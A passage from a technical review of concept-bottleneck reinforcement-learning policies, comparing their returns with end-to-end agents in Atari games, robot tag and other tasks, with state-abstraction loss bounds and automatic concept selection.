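These SCoBots also scored much lower than the ones Delfosse and colleagues reported. They scored 883 in Asterix instead of about 5,000, 293 in Seaquest instead of at least 1,055, and 0 in Kangaroo instead of at least 2,777. The developers of SCoBots supplied the trained agents, but it is unclear whether these were guided or unguided, trees or networks. The agents may have been undertrained, since the stated general rule was 200 million frames but the developers' published agents had trained for 20 million. The settings may also have differed between training and testing. If a SCoBot had learned with five frames per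 action and then played with four, every object would appear to move about a fifth less per step than during training. The 2025 scores are therefore weak evidence of what a well-trained SCoBot can do.

Object-list PPO gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers say they trained it the same way as PPO from pixels, apart from parameters adjusted for the different input. It scored higher than pixel PPO in BankHeist, Bowling, Frostbite and Pong, the same in Freeway, and lower in the other 12 games. In Breakout it scored 38 points to pixel PPO's 391, and in Kangaroo it never scored. With a large training budget, an agent given a list of named object properties could match or beat one trained from pixels in some games, but lost most of the return in others.

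In Bowling, random play scored 63 in these tests, compared with 23.1 in Delfosse and colleagues' table, so PPO's 67 is barely better than chance. Object-list PPO's 99 is a real improvement, consistent with the original SCoBots' good scores. Bowling is the only game in which agents with named concepts did better than the pixel agents in both sets of tests.

Results from four other agents suggest that focusing on objects does not in itself lower return. These agents received images that contained only the detected objects. The best of them, which sorted the objects into separate image layers, scored 91,753 in Asterix after only 40 million frames, more than ten times as much as PPO from pixels. It also scored 88,787 in StarGunner, compared with 29,288 for PPO, but only 1,800 in Kangaroo. Unlike a SCoBot, this agent kept a spatial picture of the scene, from which its network could extract any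 useful features, and it did not have to compute its actions from named values.

The 2025 tests also show that the human reference scores are far above a beginner's level. Beginners recruited online averaged −15.2 in Pong, 460 in Kangaroo and 2,626 in Seaquest after 10 to 15 minutes of practice. The human references of Delfosse and colleagues for the same games are 14.6, 3,035 and 20,182. Guided SCoBots score 2,411 in Seaquest, about the same as beginners, and play far better than beginners in Pong and Kangaroo.

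### The size of the gap

The next table shows how much performance unguided SCoBots lose to the bottleneck, in human-normalised points, against four end-to-end baselines. It uses the higher SCoBots scores from Delfosse and colleagues, and the same random and human reference scores throughout. A positive number means the end-to-end agent did better.

| Game | PPO-v5, 20 million frames | PPO-v4, 20 million frames | PPO, 200 million frames | Best pixel agent in the 2025 tests |
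|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | −36 | +65 | +42 | +62 |
| Bowling | −3 | −40 | −29 | −29 |
| Boxing | −162 | +57 | +45 | +45 |
| Freeway | +3 | +3 | −6 | +4 |
| Kangaroo | −67 | +353 | +360 | +385 |
| Pong | −2 | +10 | +2 | +8 |
| Seaquest | −1 | +1 | +4 | +609 |
| Skiing | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Tennis | −21 | −23 | – | – |

The SCoBots show no sign of scoring lower than PPO-v5, the matched agent, except by a trivial amount in Freeway. The median difference is −3, slightly in the SCoBots' favour. With guidance, their results are the same or better in most games, but there is a real loss in Boxing.

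How far SCoBots fall behind well-tuned PPO depends on the game. The gap is small in Freeway, Pong and Boxing, although the low human reference score in Boxing turns about two raw points into 45 or more normalized points. SCoBots earn between half and three-fifths of PPO's score in Asterix, and about a fifth in Kangaroo. The two well-tuned baselines have different flaws. PPO-v4 played an easier version of the games, and the later PPO agents trained for ten times as long. SCoBots show large losses against both baselines in the same two games, so it is less likely that either flaw alone explains those losses.

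Part of the Kangaroo gap arises because an agent can score more by staying on the lowest floor and punching monkeys than by climbing to the joey, and Delfosse and colleagues trained their guided SCoBots to climb. A guided agent that completes the level may therefore score lower than one that never climbs. However, the unguided SCoBots, which were not trained to climb, scored even lower than the guided ones.

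The gap between SCoBots and the best pixel agents is largest in Seaquest. C51 scored about 124,000 there, more than a hundred times the score of unguided SCoBots, though its results varied widely (95% interval 39,000 to 223,000). The column of best pixel scores also uses a different agent for each game, and no single agent could match them all. C51, for example, scored only 5 in Pong. M-DQN, a strong all-rounder, scored 5,116 in Asterix, about the same as the SCoBots, but 13,588 in Kangaroo and 18,170 in Seaquest.

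Other end-to-end agents have scored higher than these. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human reference in all 57 standard Atari games, including Skiing, where PPO does worse than chance, and Seaquest, where that reference was about 42,000 points. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, about 4,000 times the SCoBots budget. Agent57's scores show how much return is available in these games, but most of the gap between it and concept-based agents could come from differences in training and exploration. Measuring how much comes from the bottleneck would require an agent with named concepts and a budget similar to Agent57's.

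## What does a bottleneck cost in multi-robot control, and does a bypass help?

Zabounidis and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on agents that receive a short list of positions, velocities and orientations instead of pixels. In a simulated game of tag, agents with a bottleneck won far more often than agents without one, but on real robots they won two fewer games out of twenty. A bypass raised the win rate when important concepts were missing, but it also carried information that nobody could read or correct.

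### Concept layer, bypass and whitening

Each robot's network first turns its observation z into a set of internal features x. A concept layer maps x to j concept values, c(x), and a bypass layer maps the same x to k further numbers, r(x), that have no names. The action selector f receives both:

π(z) = f(c(x), r(x)).

A *hard* model has no bypass (k = 0), and a *soft* model has one (k > 0). Only the hard model is a concept bottleneck policy in the strict sense. Training pushes c(x) towards the true concept values, but r(x) has no such target.

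The bypass could therefore simply duplicate the concepts, and the selector could then ignore the named versions. To discourage this, Zabounidis and colleagues *whiten* the two sets of values together. For each batch of observations, the network computes the average μ of the combined values and their covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of values varies together. It then replaces each combined vector v with

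v′ = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ(v − μ),

where D holds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and Λ its eigenvalues. Multiplying by Dᵀ rotates the data to directions that are uncorrelated, Λ^(−1/2) rescales every direction to a variance of 1, and D rotates the result back. After full whitening, no linear formula can predict a bypass value from the concepts.

The researchers used an iterative approximation and stopped after two steps because further steps tended to destabilise training, so the decorrelation was only partial. Full whitening would also remove correlations among the concepts themselves, which is awkward when two concepts are naturally correlated, such as an opponent's distance and whether it is close enough to tag.

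### Tag in simulation

In the game, a team of defenders guards a goal against an equal number of attackers. A robot can tag a nearby opponent in front of it, which removes that opponent from play. The attackers win if any of them reaches the goal, and the defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out. Only the defenders learn. The attackers are scripted to sweep along the left side, sweep along the right side or move at random, with equal probability.

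| Concept | Meaning | Hard model | Soft model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Whether an opponent is close enough, and directly enough ahead, to tag | Yes | Yes |
| Strategy | Which script the attackers are following | Yes | Yes |
| Target | Which opponent the robot should pursue | Yes | Yes |
| Orientation | Relative angle to each opponent | Yes | No |
| Position | Relative distance to each opponent | Yes | No |

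With two robots per team, the hard model represents these concepts with 13 numbers. The soft model has 9 concept values and 23 bypass values, so most of the values reaching its action selector are unnamed. The baseline has no concepts and passes on 128 unnamed values.

The researchers trained each kind of model for 10 million steps with two random seeds, kept the best version from each run and tested it in 100 simulated games. The table gives the defenders' win rates, with the standard deviation across runs.

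| Robots per team | Hard | Soft | Baseline | Hard, concepts corrected | Soft, concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% ± 1 | 51% ± 35 | 19% ± 7 | 84% | 55% |
| 3 | 74% ± 1 | 55% ± 31 | 16% ± 6 | 80% | 57% |
| 5 | 78% ± 4 | 32% ± 1 | 31% ± 4 | 86% | 40% |

In the "corrected" columns, a program with access to the true concept values replaced every wrong prediction at every step.

The bottleneck improved performance over this baseline for every team size, by 64, 58 and 47 percentage points. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the hard models won significantly more games than both alternatives in all three settings, but their statistical test was based on games rather than training runs, and there were only two runs of each kind. This hardly matters for the hard models, whose runs agreed closely. The soft models' runs with two robots per team must have differed by about 50 points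 or more, so their average of 51% is far from the result of either run.

This baseline is too weak to represent a well-trained end-to-end agent, and it may have been worse than doing nothing. If attackers who move at random rarely reach the goal in time, a defence that stood still would win close to a third of its games. The baseline won less than a fifth with two or three robots per team. It had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, whatever the opponents did. Its network also included the whitening step, which may not have helped and which an ordinary end-to-end agent would not have.

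### What the bypass added

The soft models have a bypass but lack two of the hard models' concepts. Comparing the soft models with hard models that had shorter lists of concepts can separate the effects of these two differences.

| What the action selector receives | 2 robots per team | 3 robots per team |
|---|---|---|
| All five concepts | 83% | 74% |
| All except Strategy | 80% | 69% |
| Orientation and Position only | 80% | 72% |
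| Range, Strategy and Target only | 23% | 27% |
| Range, Strategy and Target, plus a bypass | 51% | 55% |

Only the last two rows give a like-for-like test of the bypass. Adding it roughly doubled the win rate and recovered about half of the win rate lost to the missing concepts. The gain was unreliable, since the soft models' results varied widely between runs. With five robots per team, the soft model did no better than the baseline.

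The soft model fell short because it had difficulty learning to extract the robots' positions and orientations with only the reward as a training signal. The observation contained this information for every robot, and the bypass could have carried it to the selector. No experiment combined a bypass with all five concepts, so the results don't show whether a bypass helps or harms a policy whose list of concepts is already good enough.

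The table also suggests that the hard models' advantage came mostly from simple geometry. People chose the five concepts by hand to suit the game, and a model with only angles and distances did almost as well as one with all five. It lacked the two concepts that come close to giving advice, Target, which indicates whom to chase, and Strategy, which indicates where the attackers will go. A network could compute the angles and distances from the positions and orientations it already receives. An ordinary network given relative angles and distances as input might therefore close much of the gap, and it would be a fairer baseline.

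### Tag with real robots

Zabounidis and colleagues then ran the policies for two-robot teams on four small Khepera IV robots, without further training. A motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions and orientations. The real robots accelerated and turned differently from the simulated ones. Tagged robots also had to drive out of the play area instead of vanishing, so they briefly became obstacles. Each policy played 20 games.

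| Policy | Wins as trained | Wins with concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5 of 20 (25%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Soft | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Baseline | 7 of 20 (35%) | – |

The bottleneck policy's win rate is now 10 points below the baseline's, though that is a difference of two games and could easily be chance. The baseline's modest win rate did not fall because it drives in circles, which doesn't depend on reading the opponents correctly. Its win rate even rose from 19% in simulation, perhaps because the real attackers moved and turned more slowly.

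The hard model's concept predictor, in contrast, named the wrong target 92% of the time, although there were only two opponents to choose from. Its mean squared error for orientation rose from 0.10 to 3.48 square radians. Always answering "straight ahead" would give an error of about 3.3 if opponents were equally likely to be in any direction.

With corrected concepts, the performance loss can be split approximately into the parts defined earlier. The concept-set difference is 35 − 95 = −60 points and the prediction difference is 95 − 25 = +70 points, for a total of +10. The action selector performed well on real robots when its inputs were correct, so almost all the damage came from errors in those inputs.

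Correcting only orientation and position won 16 games, whereas correcting only range, strategy and target won 4. Oddly, correcting everything except strategy won just 12. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that correcting range and target led to larger errors in the predicted strategy, but the gap between 12 and 16 wins could also be due to chance.

Most of this gain may not have required a corrector with perfect knowledge. The motion-capture system already supplied positions and orientations, and a fixed formula could have computed the relative angles and distances from them, much as SCoBots compute relations between objects. The 16 wins suggest how well such a design might have done.

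Correction did not help the soft model at all. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to the bypass, which carries features that are distorted by the move from simulation to reality and that no one can overwrite. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it, because the soft model had only range, strategy and target to correct, and correcting those three did not help the hard model either. Any policy with inaccurate information about its opponents' positions will probably lose. In a hard model a person can replace a wrong angle, but in a soft model the same error is spread across 23 unlabelled numbers.

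### Cooking, cleaning and capturing flags

In the doctoral thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) tested concept bottlenecks without a bypass on three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. In one, two cooks gather tomatoes and deliver soup. In another, agents harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. The third is capture the flag. Each agent sees its own position and orientation and a picture of the 5 × 5 cells around it. From these it estimates concepts such as where the other agents are, which way they face and whether they are carrying a dish.

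Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ, the weight on the concept loss, and tested each policy over 100 episodes with each of five random seeds.

| Concept weight λ | Return compared with PPO without a concept loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.5 | About equal |
| Above 0.75 | Lower |
| 5 and 10 | Zero in every setting except the easiest kitchen |

At high values of λ, the gradient of the concept loss outweighs the gradient of the reward, so the agent learns to describe the game but not to play it. Zabounidis and colleagues leave such a weight out of their published formula, but their training settings list a concept-loss coefficient of 10, and their hard models did well. The two weights are not directly comparable because the losses and rewards differ in scale, but the contrast shows that a value that is safe in one task may ruin an agent's performance in another.

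Equal return at low λ is good evidence that the concept loss itself need not reduce return. It is weaker evidence about the bottleneck, because Grupen's baseline has the same architecture, including the narrow layer where the concepts would be. If passing all information through that layer lowers return, it does so equally for both agents, and comparing them doesn't reveal the reduction. Measuring the bottleneck's full effect would require an agent without the narrow layer.

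A low λ also leaves room for the concept values to carry extra information, as happens in jointly trained image classifiers. Grupen checked for this in the river-cleaning game by replacing every estimate with the true value, and return fell slightly. The true values can include things an agent can't see from where it stands, so using them should, if anything, have raised return. The small drop therefore suggests that the action selector relied a little on quirks of the estimates. In the easiest kitchen, an agent whose concept predictor learned only from the concept labels, and not from the reward, earned about as much as one trained jointly. Training the predictor this way doesn't reward it for putting extra information in the concepts, so leakage probably wasn't what kept returns high there.

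When a policy has no bypass, overwriting its concepts can also show what a team relies on. Grupen replaced each cook's estimates about its partner with fixed values. The return collapsed for a team that had divided the work, with one cook fetching tomatoes and the other carrying dishes, but did not change for a team whose members each made soup alone. Overwriting one concept at a time showed that the cooperating cooks depended almost entirely on which way the partner was facing. When Grupen removed that concept and retrained the agents, they relied mainly on whether the partner was holding soup.

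### Can concepts still explain an action?

In a hard model, two situations with identical concept values always lead to the same action probabilities. If a robot tags when Range is 1 and not when it is 0, with the other concepts unchanged, Range caused the difference. A bypass removes this guarantee because the decision can also depend on something in r(x). Even if the concept values are correct, a person reading them cannot tell when this happens.

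A bypass would make Grupen's test of cooperation ambiguous in the same way. If overwriting all of a cook's concept estimates about its partner left the return unchanged, the two might be working independently, or information about the partner might be reaching the cook through the bypass.

Whitening only partly addresses the problem, because it removes linear correlation and nothing else. Suppose a concept x gives an opponent's sideways offset and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The correlation between x and x² is then zero, but a bypass that carries x² reveals exactly how far to the side the opponent is, though not on which side. In a follow-up on image classifiers, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, make this point and also try penalising mutual information, a measure that is zero only when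 two sets of values are fully independent. Since it is unclear how low such a measure must be, they propose testing a trained model by swapping its inputs:

| Change to the model's inputs | Expected result if the concepts suffice and the model uses them |
|---|---|
| Replace predicted concepts with true ones | Matches a model without a bypass |
| Replace concepts with those of another random input | Falls to near chance |
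| Replace bypass values with those of another random input | Stays about the same |

If the concepts are incomplete, a performance drop in the last test is acceptable, because the bypass is then meant to contribute. The test measures how much of the performance the concepts don't account for.

The tag experiments include only the first of these tests, plus some in which the researchers fixed a concept's value. Forcing Range to 1 made tagging much more likely, and forcing Strategy to "left" or "right" moved a hard model's defenders to that side. Such tests show that a concept influences behaviour, but in a soft model they would not show that it is the main reason for an action. Zabounidis and colleagues expect a policy to become harder to interpret as its bypass grows, but they did not vary the size of the bypass to test this.

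Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem with correction in image classifiers in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. They gave classifiers unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs with added noise, and then corrected the concepts. With every concept corrected, a plain bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because nothing from the noisy image reached the final step. A classifier with a bypass remained much less accurate on noisy images because the bypass still carried distorted features. This is clearer evidence for the explanation that the robot experiment only weakly supports, although the study didn't involve agents.

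Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose shrinking the bypass when the model is unsure of its concepts. They multiply each concept's share of the bypass by 1 − H, where H is the prediction's uncertainty, from 0 to 1. In their tests, this kept most of the bypass's benefit on familiar images and made correction work better on unfamiliar ones. This method would help a robot only if its predictor became uncertain when it was wrong, but predictors can be confidently wrong.

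### Switching between rules and a network

Instead of mixing named and unnamed information inside one network, a designer can give each its own policy. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, do this for Atari games, combining a neural policy that sees pixels with a set of logical rules about objects:

π(s) = β·π_neural(pixels) + (1 − β)·π_rules(objects).

Choosing an action from this mixture is equivalent to letting the neural policy act with probability β. β changes from moment to moment according to further rules, such as "use the neural policy if a monkey is close" in Kangaroo. GPT-4o wrote the rules from people's descriptions of the game, and training adjusted the rules' weights. The researchers deliberately left punching, shooting and jumping out of the descriptions, so the neural policy had to learn them.

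| Game | BlendRL | SCoBots | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 12,619 | 4,050 | 790 | 2,696 |
| Seaquest | 4,204 | 2,411 | 837 | 2,794 |
| Donkey Kong | 3,541 | 427 | 2,080 | 253 |

BlendRL has the highest score in every row, but the PPO figures for Kangaroo and Seaquest are the same low scores that Delfosse and colleagues reported for PPO-v5. In Kangaroo, PPO with better settings scored over 13,000, slightly more than BlendRL. BlendRL also played an easier version of Kangaroo, without falling coconuts and with the first level repeated. The Seaquest result is more convincing, because Shindo and colleagues did not modify the game and BlendRL scored more than twice as much as any PPO agent discussed so far. BlendRL has a rule for surfacing when oxygen is low, which PPO often failed to learn to do.

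The value of β shows when an explanation applies. If it is near 0, the action came from rules a person can read, but those rules explain less as β approaches 1. In these games the neural policy takes over when enemies are close, so the rules explain navigation but not most of the dangerous moments. Making the switch readable did not reduce performance. In a separate comparison, agents with a rule-based switch earned about twice the return of agents with a neural switch, whose weights tended to settle on a single policy.

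### Concepts as a training signal only

*CDE* (Concept-Driven Exploration; Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the bottleneck altogether. Its robot arm uses a wrist camera to learn tasks such as opening a microwave or lifting an object. The only concept is the outline of the object that matters for the task, which a vision-language model marks in each training image. The network must reconstruct this outline from its internal features, and the reconstruction error serves as both a loss and an extra reward. The reward draws the arm towards views of the object where the network can't yet reconstruct the outline well. After training, the arm no longer needs the vision-language model.

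With outlines from the vision-language model, this method beat agents trained from images alone on four of five simulated tasks. In one set of tests, its success rate across all five tasks averaged 88%, compared with 44% without the extra reward, so better exploration accounted for much of the benefit. On a real arm, it lifted the object in 8 of 10 attempts without further training, though the researchers report no baseline for that test.

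The actions depend on the network's internal features and not on the outline itself, so the method doesn't guarantee that the concept explains what the arm does. In the knob-turning task, the vision-language model's outlines overlapped with the true ones by less than 1%, yet the method still outperformed its baselines. The network can hardly have learned an accurate picture of the knob from those outlines. In the tag game, too, learning to predict concepts may have mattered more than forcing every decision through them. A soft model with all five concepts would have tested that directly.

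## How much is lost when the concepts leave out something the task needs?

When a list of concepts leaves out useful information, the policy loses return that training cannot recover. This loss, written earlier as B − B_c, can be large. In the tag game, removing the angles and distances to the opponents cut the win rate from 83% to 23%. The loss can also be zero, even when the concepts leave out most of the state, because many details of a state don't affect what the agent should do.

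### Concepts as a way of grouping states

A *state abstraction* is a function that groups many detailed states into one coarser state. Raman and colleagues treat a set of concepts as a state abstraction in which each group has a human description. With k yes-or-no concepts, there are at most 2^k groups, one for each combination of answers.

Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. At each step, the agent moves left, moves right or stays. It earns 1 for each step that begins in state 1 or 3 and nothing otherwise. The policy may use only one of two concepts, "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3". They give returns of 9.5 for the first and 9.1 for the second, which match a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in each state.

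An agent that observes its exact state stays in state 1 or 3 and gets a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From state 2 or 4, it gets no reward for one step and then reaches a rewarding state, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average is 9.5.

The parity concept allows the same behaviour, because the agent can stay if the number is odd and move right if it is even. It can't tell state 1 from state 3, but it doesn't need to, since it stays in both.

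The other concept separates state 3 from the rest, so the agent must take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. If that action were to stay put, an agent in state 2 or 4 would be stuck there with no reward. The best it can do is keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3. The table shows the results for moving right, and moving left gives the same average.

| Starting state | Full information | "Even" | "Divisible by 3" |
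|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 |
| **Average** | **9.5** | **9.5** | **9.07** |

The whole loss comes from state 1, which the agent leaves when it should stay. Starting in state 4 also leads to a loss because the agent then passes through state 1.

To measure how badly a set of concepts mixes up different situations, let Q*(s, a) be the optimal action value, the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The abstraction error is then

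ε = max |Q*(s, a) − Q*(s′, a)|,

where the maximum runs over all actions a and all pairs of states s and s′ with the same concept values. In the ring, parity has an abstraction error of 0, since states 1 and 3 have identical action values and so do states 2 and 4. For divisibility by 3, ε is 1.9. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 but only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in state 2.

An agent can lose nothing even when ε is positive. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) describes Upworld, a grid of ten rows and four columns in which the agent earns reward for reaching the top. All the states in a row have the same action values, so grouping them by row reduces 40 states to 10 with ε = 0. Putting all 40 states into a single group would make ε positive, but the agent would still lose nothing, because moving up is the best action everywhere.

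### How much an abstraction error can cost

Abel and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then from every state s

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

V*(s) is the best possible return from s, and V_c(s) is the return of the policy that is optimal when each group counts as a single state. The proof has three steps.

1. A group's action value is an average over its members, so grouping introduces an error of at most ε at each step. The value also depends on the groups that the agent reaches later, which have errors of their own, discounted by γ per step. The total error is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).
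2. The agent picks the action with the highest group value. The action that is really best may look worse than it is by ε/(1 − γ), and the chosen action may look better than it is by the same amount. A single choice can therefore cost up to 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted costs multiplies the limit by another 1/(1 − γ).

The limit on the loss is very loose for typical discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000, but no policy can collect a return of more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100. For this γ, the limit is informative only when ε is below 0.005. Even in the ring, where γ is 0.9, the limit for divisibility by 3 is 380, while the largest actual loss from any starting state is 0.9.

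One reason is that ε depends on the single worst pair of states, even if the agent almost never visits them. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, shows how rarely visited states can substantially reduce performance in a related planning method that assigns one value to each group of states. In his example, the agent spends nearly all its time in two equally good states. Each is grouped with many rarely visited states, which give a small negative reward in the first group and a small positive reward in the second. If the planner weights all states equally, it counts this small difference as if it recurred at every step, and so values the first group far below the second. The agent then takes a penalty at every step to stay in the second group, with no benefit.

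The loss in such tasks can come arbitrarily close to a limit that also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². Van Roy found that weighting each state by how often the policy visits it removes one of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ), but no algorithm known at the time was guaranteed to find such a solution.

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2019) later proved a better guarantee for a particular learning algorithm in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States*. In episodes of H steps, its eventual loss is at most 6εH, so the loss per step doesn't grow with the length of the episode. For ε = 0.1 and 100 steps, that is 60 out of a possible 100 points, much better than 2,000 but still too loose to predict an agent's score. They also point out that many common methods can lose more. For example, an agent that learns from randomly chosen stored experience can, in the worst case, lose an amount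 proportional to εH at every step. The loss therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the concepts, and none of these guarantees covers PPO, which most concept bottleneck studies use.

Actual losses can be gradual or sudden. Abel and colleagues solved several small tasks exactly, merged states with similar action values, and measured the return of the resulting policies. In a random task with 100 states, return fell smoothly as they raised ε, the difference in action values allowed within a group. In Taxi, where the agent has to take passengers to their destinations, return stayed the same up to an ε of about 0.025 and then dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that once the grouping hides something essential, the agent can't complete the task and gets no reward. In a task like this, dropping one concept may have no effect, but dropping one more may reduce the return to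 zero.

### Choosing concepts automatically

Raman and colleagues use these ideas to decide which concepts a policy should keep. A shorter list is easier for a person to follow, but finding the best one by trial and error would require training a policy for every possible subset. They prove that the selection problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts from an end-to-end agent already trained on the task. It collects states from that agent's play, estimates their action values with another network, and computes the largest difference in value between each pair of states. It then selects at most k concepts to minimise the sum of these differences over all pairs that the concepts don't separate. The concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the end-to-end agent takes different actions,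 or a somewhat lower share if no set of k concepts reaches 75%.

The search is practical because most combinations of concept values never occur. The researchers' list for Pong has 228 yes-or-no concepts, which could form 2^228 combinations, but only 1,951 appeared in 200,000 steps of play. DRS took less than ten minutes in every task, not counting the training of the end-to-end agent.

Raman and colleagues prove that one version of DRS finds the set of k concepts with the smallest possible ε. That version separates pairs strictly in order of their difference in value and has no 75% rule. In their experiments, they added the rule and dropped the strict ordering, which had lowered return in CartPole. The algorithm they tested therefore minimises a total instead of the worst case, and the proof doesn't apply to it. This matters less because even the smallest possible ε usually gives no useful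 guarantee about return.

A variant called DRS-log allows for mistakes by the concept predictor. If two states differ in one concept and the predictor is right about it with probability δ, independently in each state, the two predictions differ with probability δ² + (1 − δ)². This is 90.5% for δ = 0.95 and 74.5% for δ = 0.85. Under DRS-log, it can therefore be worth keeping several concepts that separate the same important pair of states.

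### Tests in five tasks

Raman and colleagues tested the method in Pong, Boxing and three other tasks: CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; MiniGrid, where it fetches a key and unlocks a door in a small grid; and a glucose task, where it chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every concept is a threshold test on a quantity, such as whether the ball's horizontal velocity is below −1.

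The researchers kept a quarter of the concepts in each task (3 of 12 in CartPole, 11 of 44 in MiniGrid and 57 of 228 in Pong), then trained policies with PPO on six random seeds. They compared DRS with three simpler methods: choosing concepts at random, choosing those that vary most between states, and greedily choosing those whose values go with similar action values.

| Task | Lead of DRS over the best simpler method, true concepts | Same comparison, predicted concepts |
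|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | At least 58% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | At or near the best score |
| Boxing | 5% | At or near the best score |
| Glucose | 44% | – |
| Pong | Did poorly | At or near the best score |

The glucose task has no separate result for predicted concepts because the predictor there made no mistakes.

These percentages show that the choice of concepts matters, especially in CartPole, but they don't measure how much performance the bottleneck loses, because they compare one concept set with another rather than with the end-to-end agent. They are also ratios of scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so they depend on where the scale starts. For glucose, the researchers set the ends of the scale after seeing how the policies performed. The glucose result is also uncertain because an appendix gives DRS a lead of 131% with ten concepts, while the main text gives 44% for what appears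 to be the same setting.

Raman and colleagues say little about why DRS failed in Pong with true concepts. They suggest that its chosen concepts make better use of uncertainty when a network predicts them. A simpler explanation may be the form of the inputs. A true concept is either 0 or 1, but the researchers gave the policy predictions as unrounded scores. A score for "the paddle is above the middle" may be higher when the paddle is far above the middle than when it is barely above it. The predicted concepts could then give the policy more information than the true ones, much like the leakage in jointly trained image classifiers. If so, some of the good results with predicted concepts come from information that a person wouldn't expect from reading the concept names.

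The CartPole scores show the size of the loss more clearly because the maximum is known. An episode is worth up to 500 points, which the researchers rescale to 100. With only two concepts, the score never rose above 38 (190 points), however accurate the concepts were. With three concepts and predictors that were 95% accurate, it reached 77 (385 points). Predictors that were only 85% accurate limited the score to 43, even with more concepts. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight situations, so 77 is surprisingly good, but it is still 115 points short of 500.

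In MiniGrid, predictors with 95% accuracy were enough for a score of 93. Adding concepts raised the score that agents eventually reached, and more accurate predictions helped them reach it sooner, which suggests that missing concepts and wrong concepts affect performance differently. The same pattern is less clear in CartPole, where small changes in the concepts or in training had a large effect on the score.

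The concepts that DRS chose in MiniGrid also show what the task requires. On average, it kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, which the variance and greedy methods left out. It kept none of the ten concepts for the horizontal positions of the key and the door, which a person writing the list might have considered essential. DRS did equally well when it chose concepts using an end-to-end agent trained for only 100,000 steps instead of a fully trained one, while the variance and greedy methods scored at least 18% lower.

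Raman and colleagues also applied DRS to the bird photographs used in earlier work on concept bottlenecks. From 312 attributes, it picked the same 112 that researchers had chosen by hand, and with only 80 it came within 0.6% of the performance of the hand-picked set. But choosing the attributes that varied most also recovered the 112, so this test provides little evidence on the value of considering decisions when selecting attributes.

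### Correcting half of the concepts

In another experiment, the researchers simulated a person correcting some of the predictions while the agent runs. They weakened the agents, in most tasks by cutting training short, and replaced the predictions for a random half of the selected concepts with the true values. After the corrections, policies with concepts from DRS outscored the best alternative by 40% in CartPole, 87% in MiniGrid, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

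Much of this lead existed before any concepts were corrected. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised the DRS policy's own score by only 7%, and correcting three-quarters raised it by 30%. The experiment shows that a policy with well-chosen concepts keeps its lead as concepts are corrected. DRS-log sometimes did worse after corrections because it had chosen its concepts to suit the predictor's original error rates.

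Raman and colleagues also offer a theorem that concept sets with a smaller ε do better at any level of correction. It assumes that a smaller ε means a higher return when all concepts are correct, and that the ranking of two concept sets stays the same when their accuracy changes. Together, these assumptions are close to the conclusion itself, so the theorem adds little to the experimental evidence.

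### When the concepts contain the whole state

If the concepts contain the full state, no performance need be lost to missing information. CartPole's state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. If a policy receives all four exactly, no two states have the same concept values, so ε is 0 and the best concept-based policy is as good as the best policy of any kind. A concept-based agent may still score lower than an end-to-end agent, but only because it learned less well or received wrong values.

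The CartPole agents of Raman and colleagues lost return because their concepts describe the same four numbers coarsely. The full list of 12 concepts has two thresholds each for position and angle, which divide each into three intervals, and four for each of the two velocities, which divide each into five. Together they distinguish at most 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 situations. A person might describe both a policy that uses these concepts and one that uses the exact numbers as using "position, velocity, angle and angular velocity", but only the one with the exact numbers is certain to lose no information.

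A good score in CartPole is therefore weak evidence that concept bottlenecks generally reduce performance only a little. People can write down everything that matters in CartPole, and almost everything in Pong. It is much harder to do this for the layout of a maze or the shape of a crumpled towel that a robot has to fold. In such tasks, nobody can compute ε directly, because that requires the optimal action values.

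An end-to-end agent could provide a partial check for missing concepts. If two states have the same value for every available concept but the agent's estimated action values for them are very different, the list is probably missing something. The check wouldn't show what is missing, and it works only if an end-to-end agent can already do the task reasonably well. DRS doesn't run this check. It merges states that agree on every available concept before it starts, and it can choose only from the concepts people have supplied.

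### A narrow channel or a human vocabulary?

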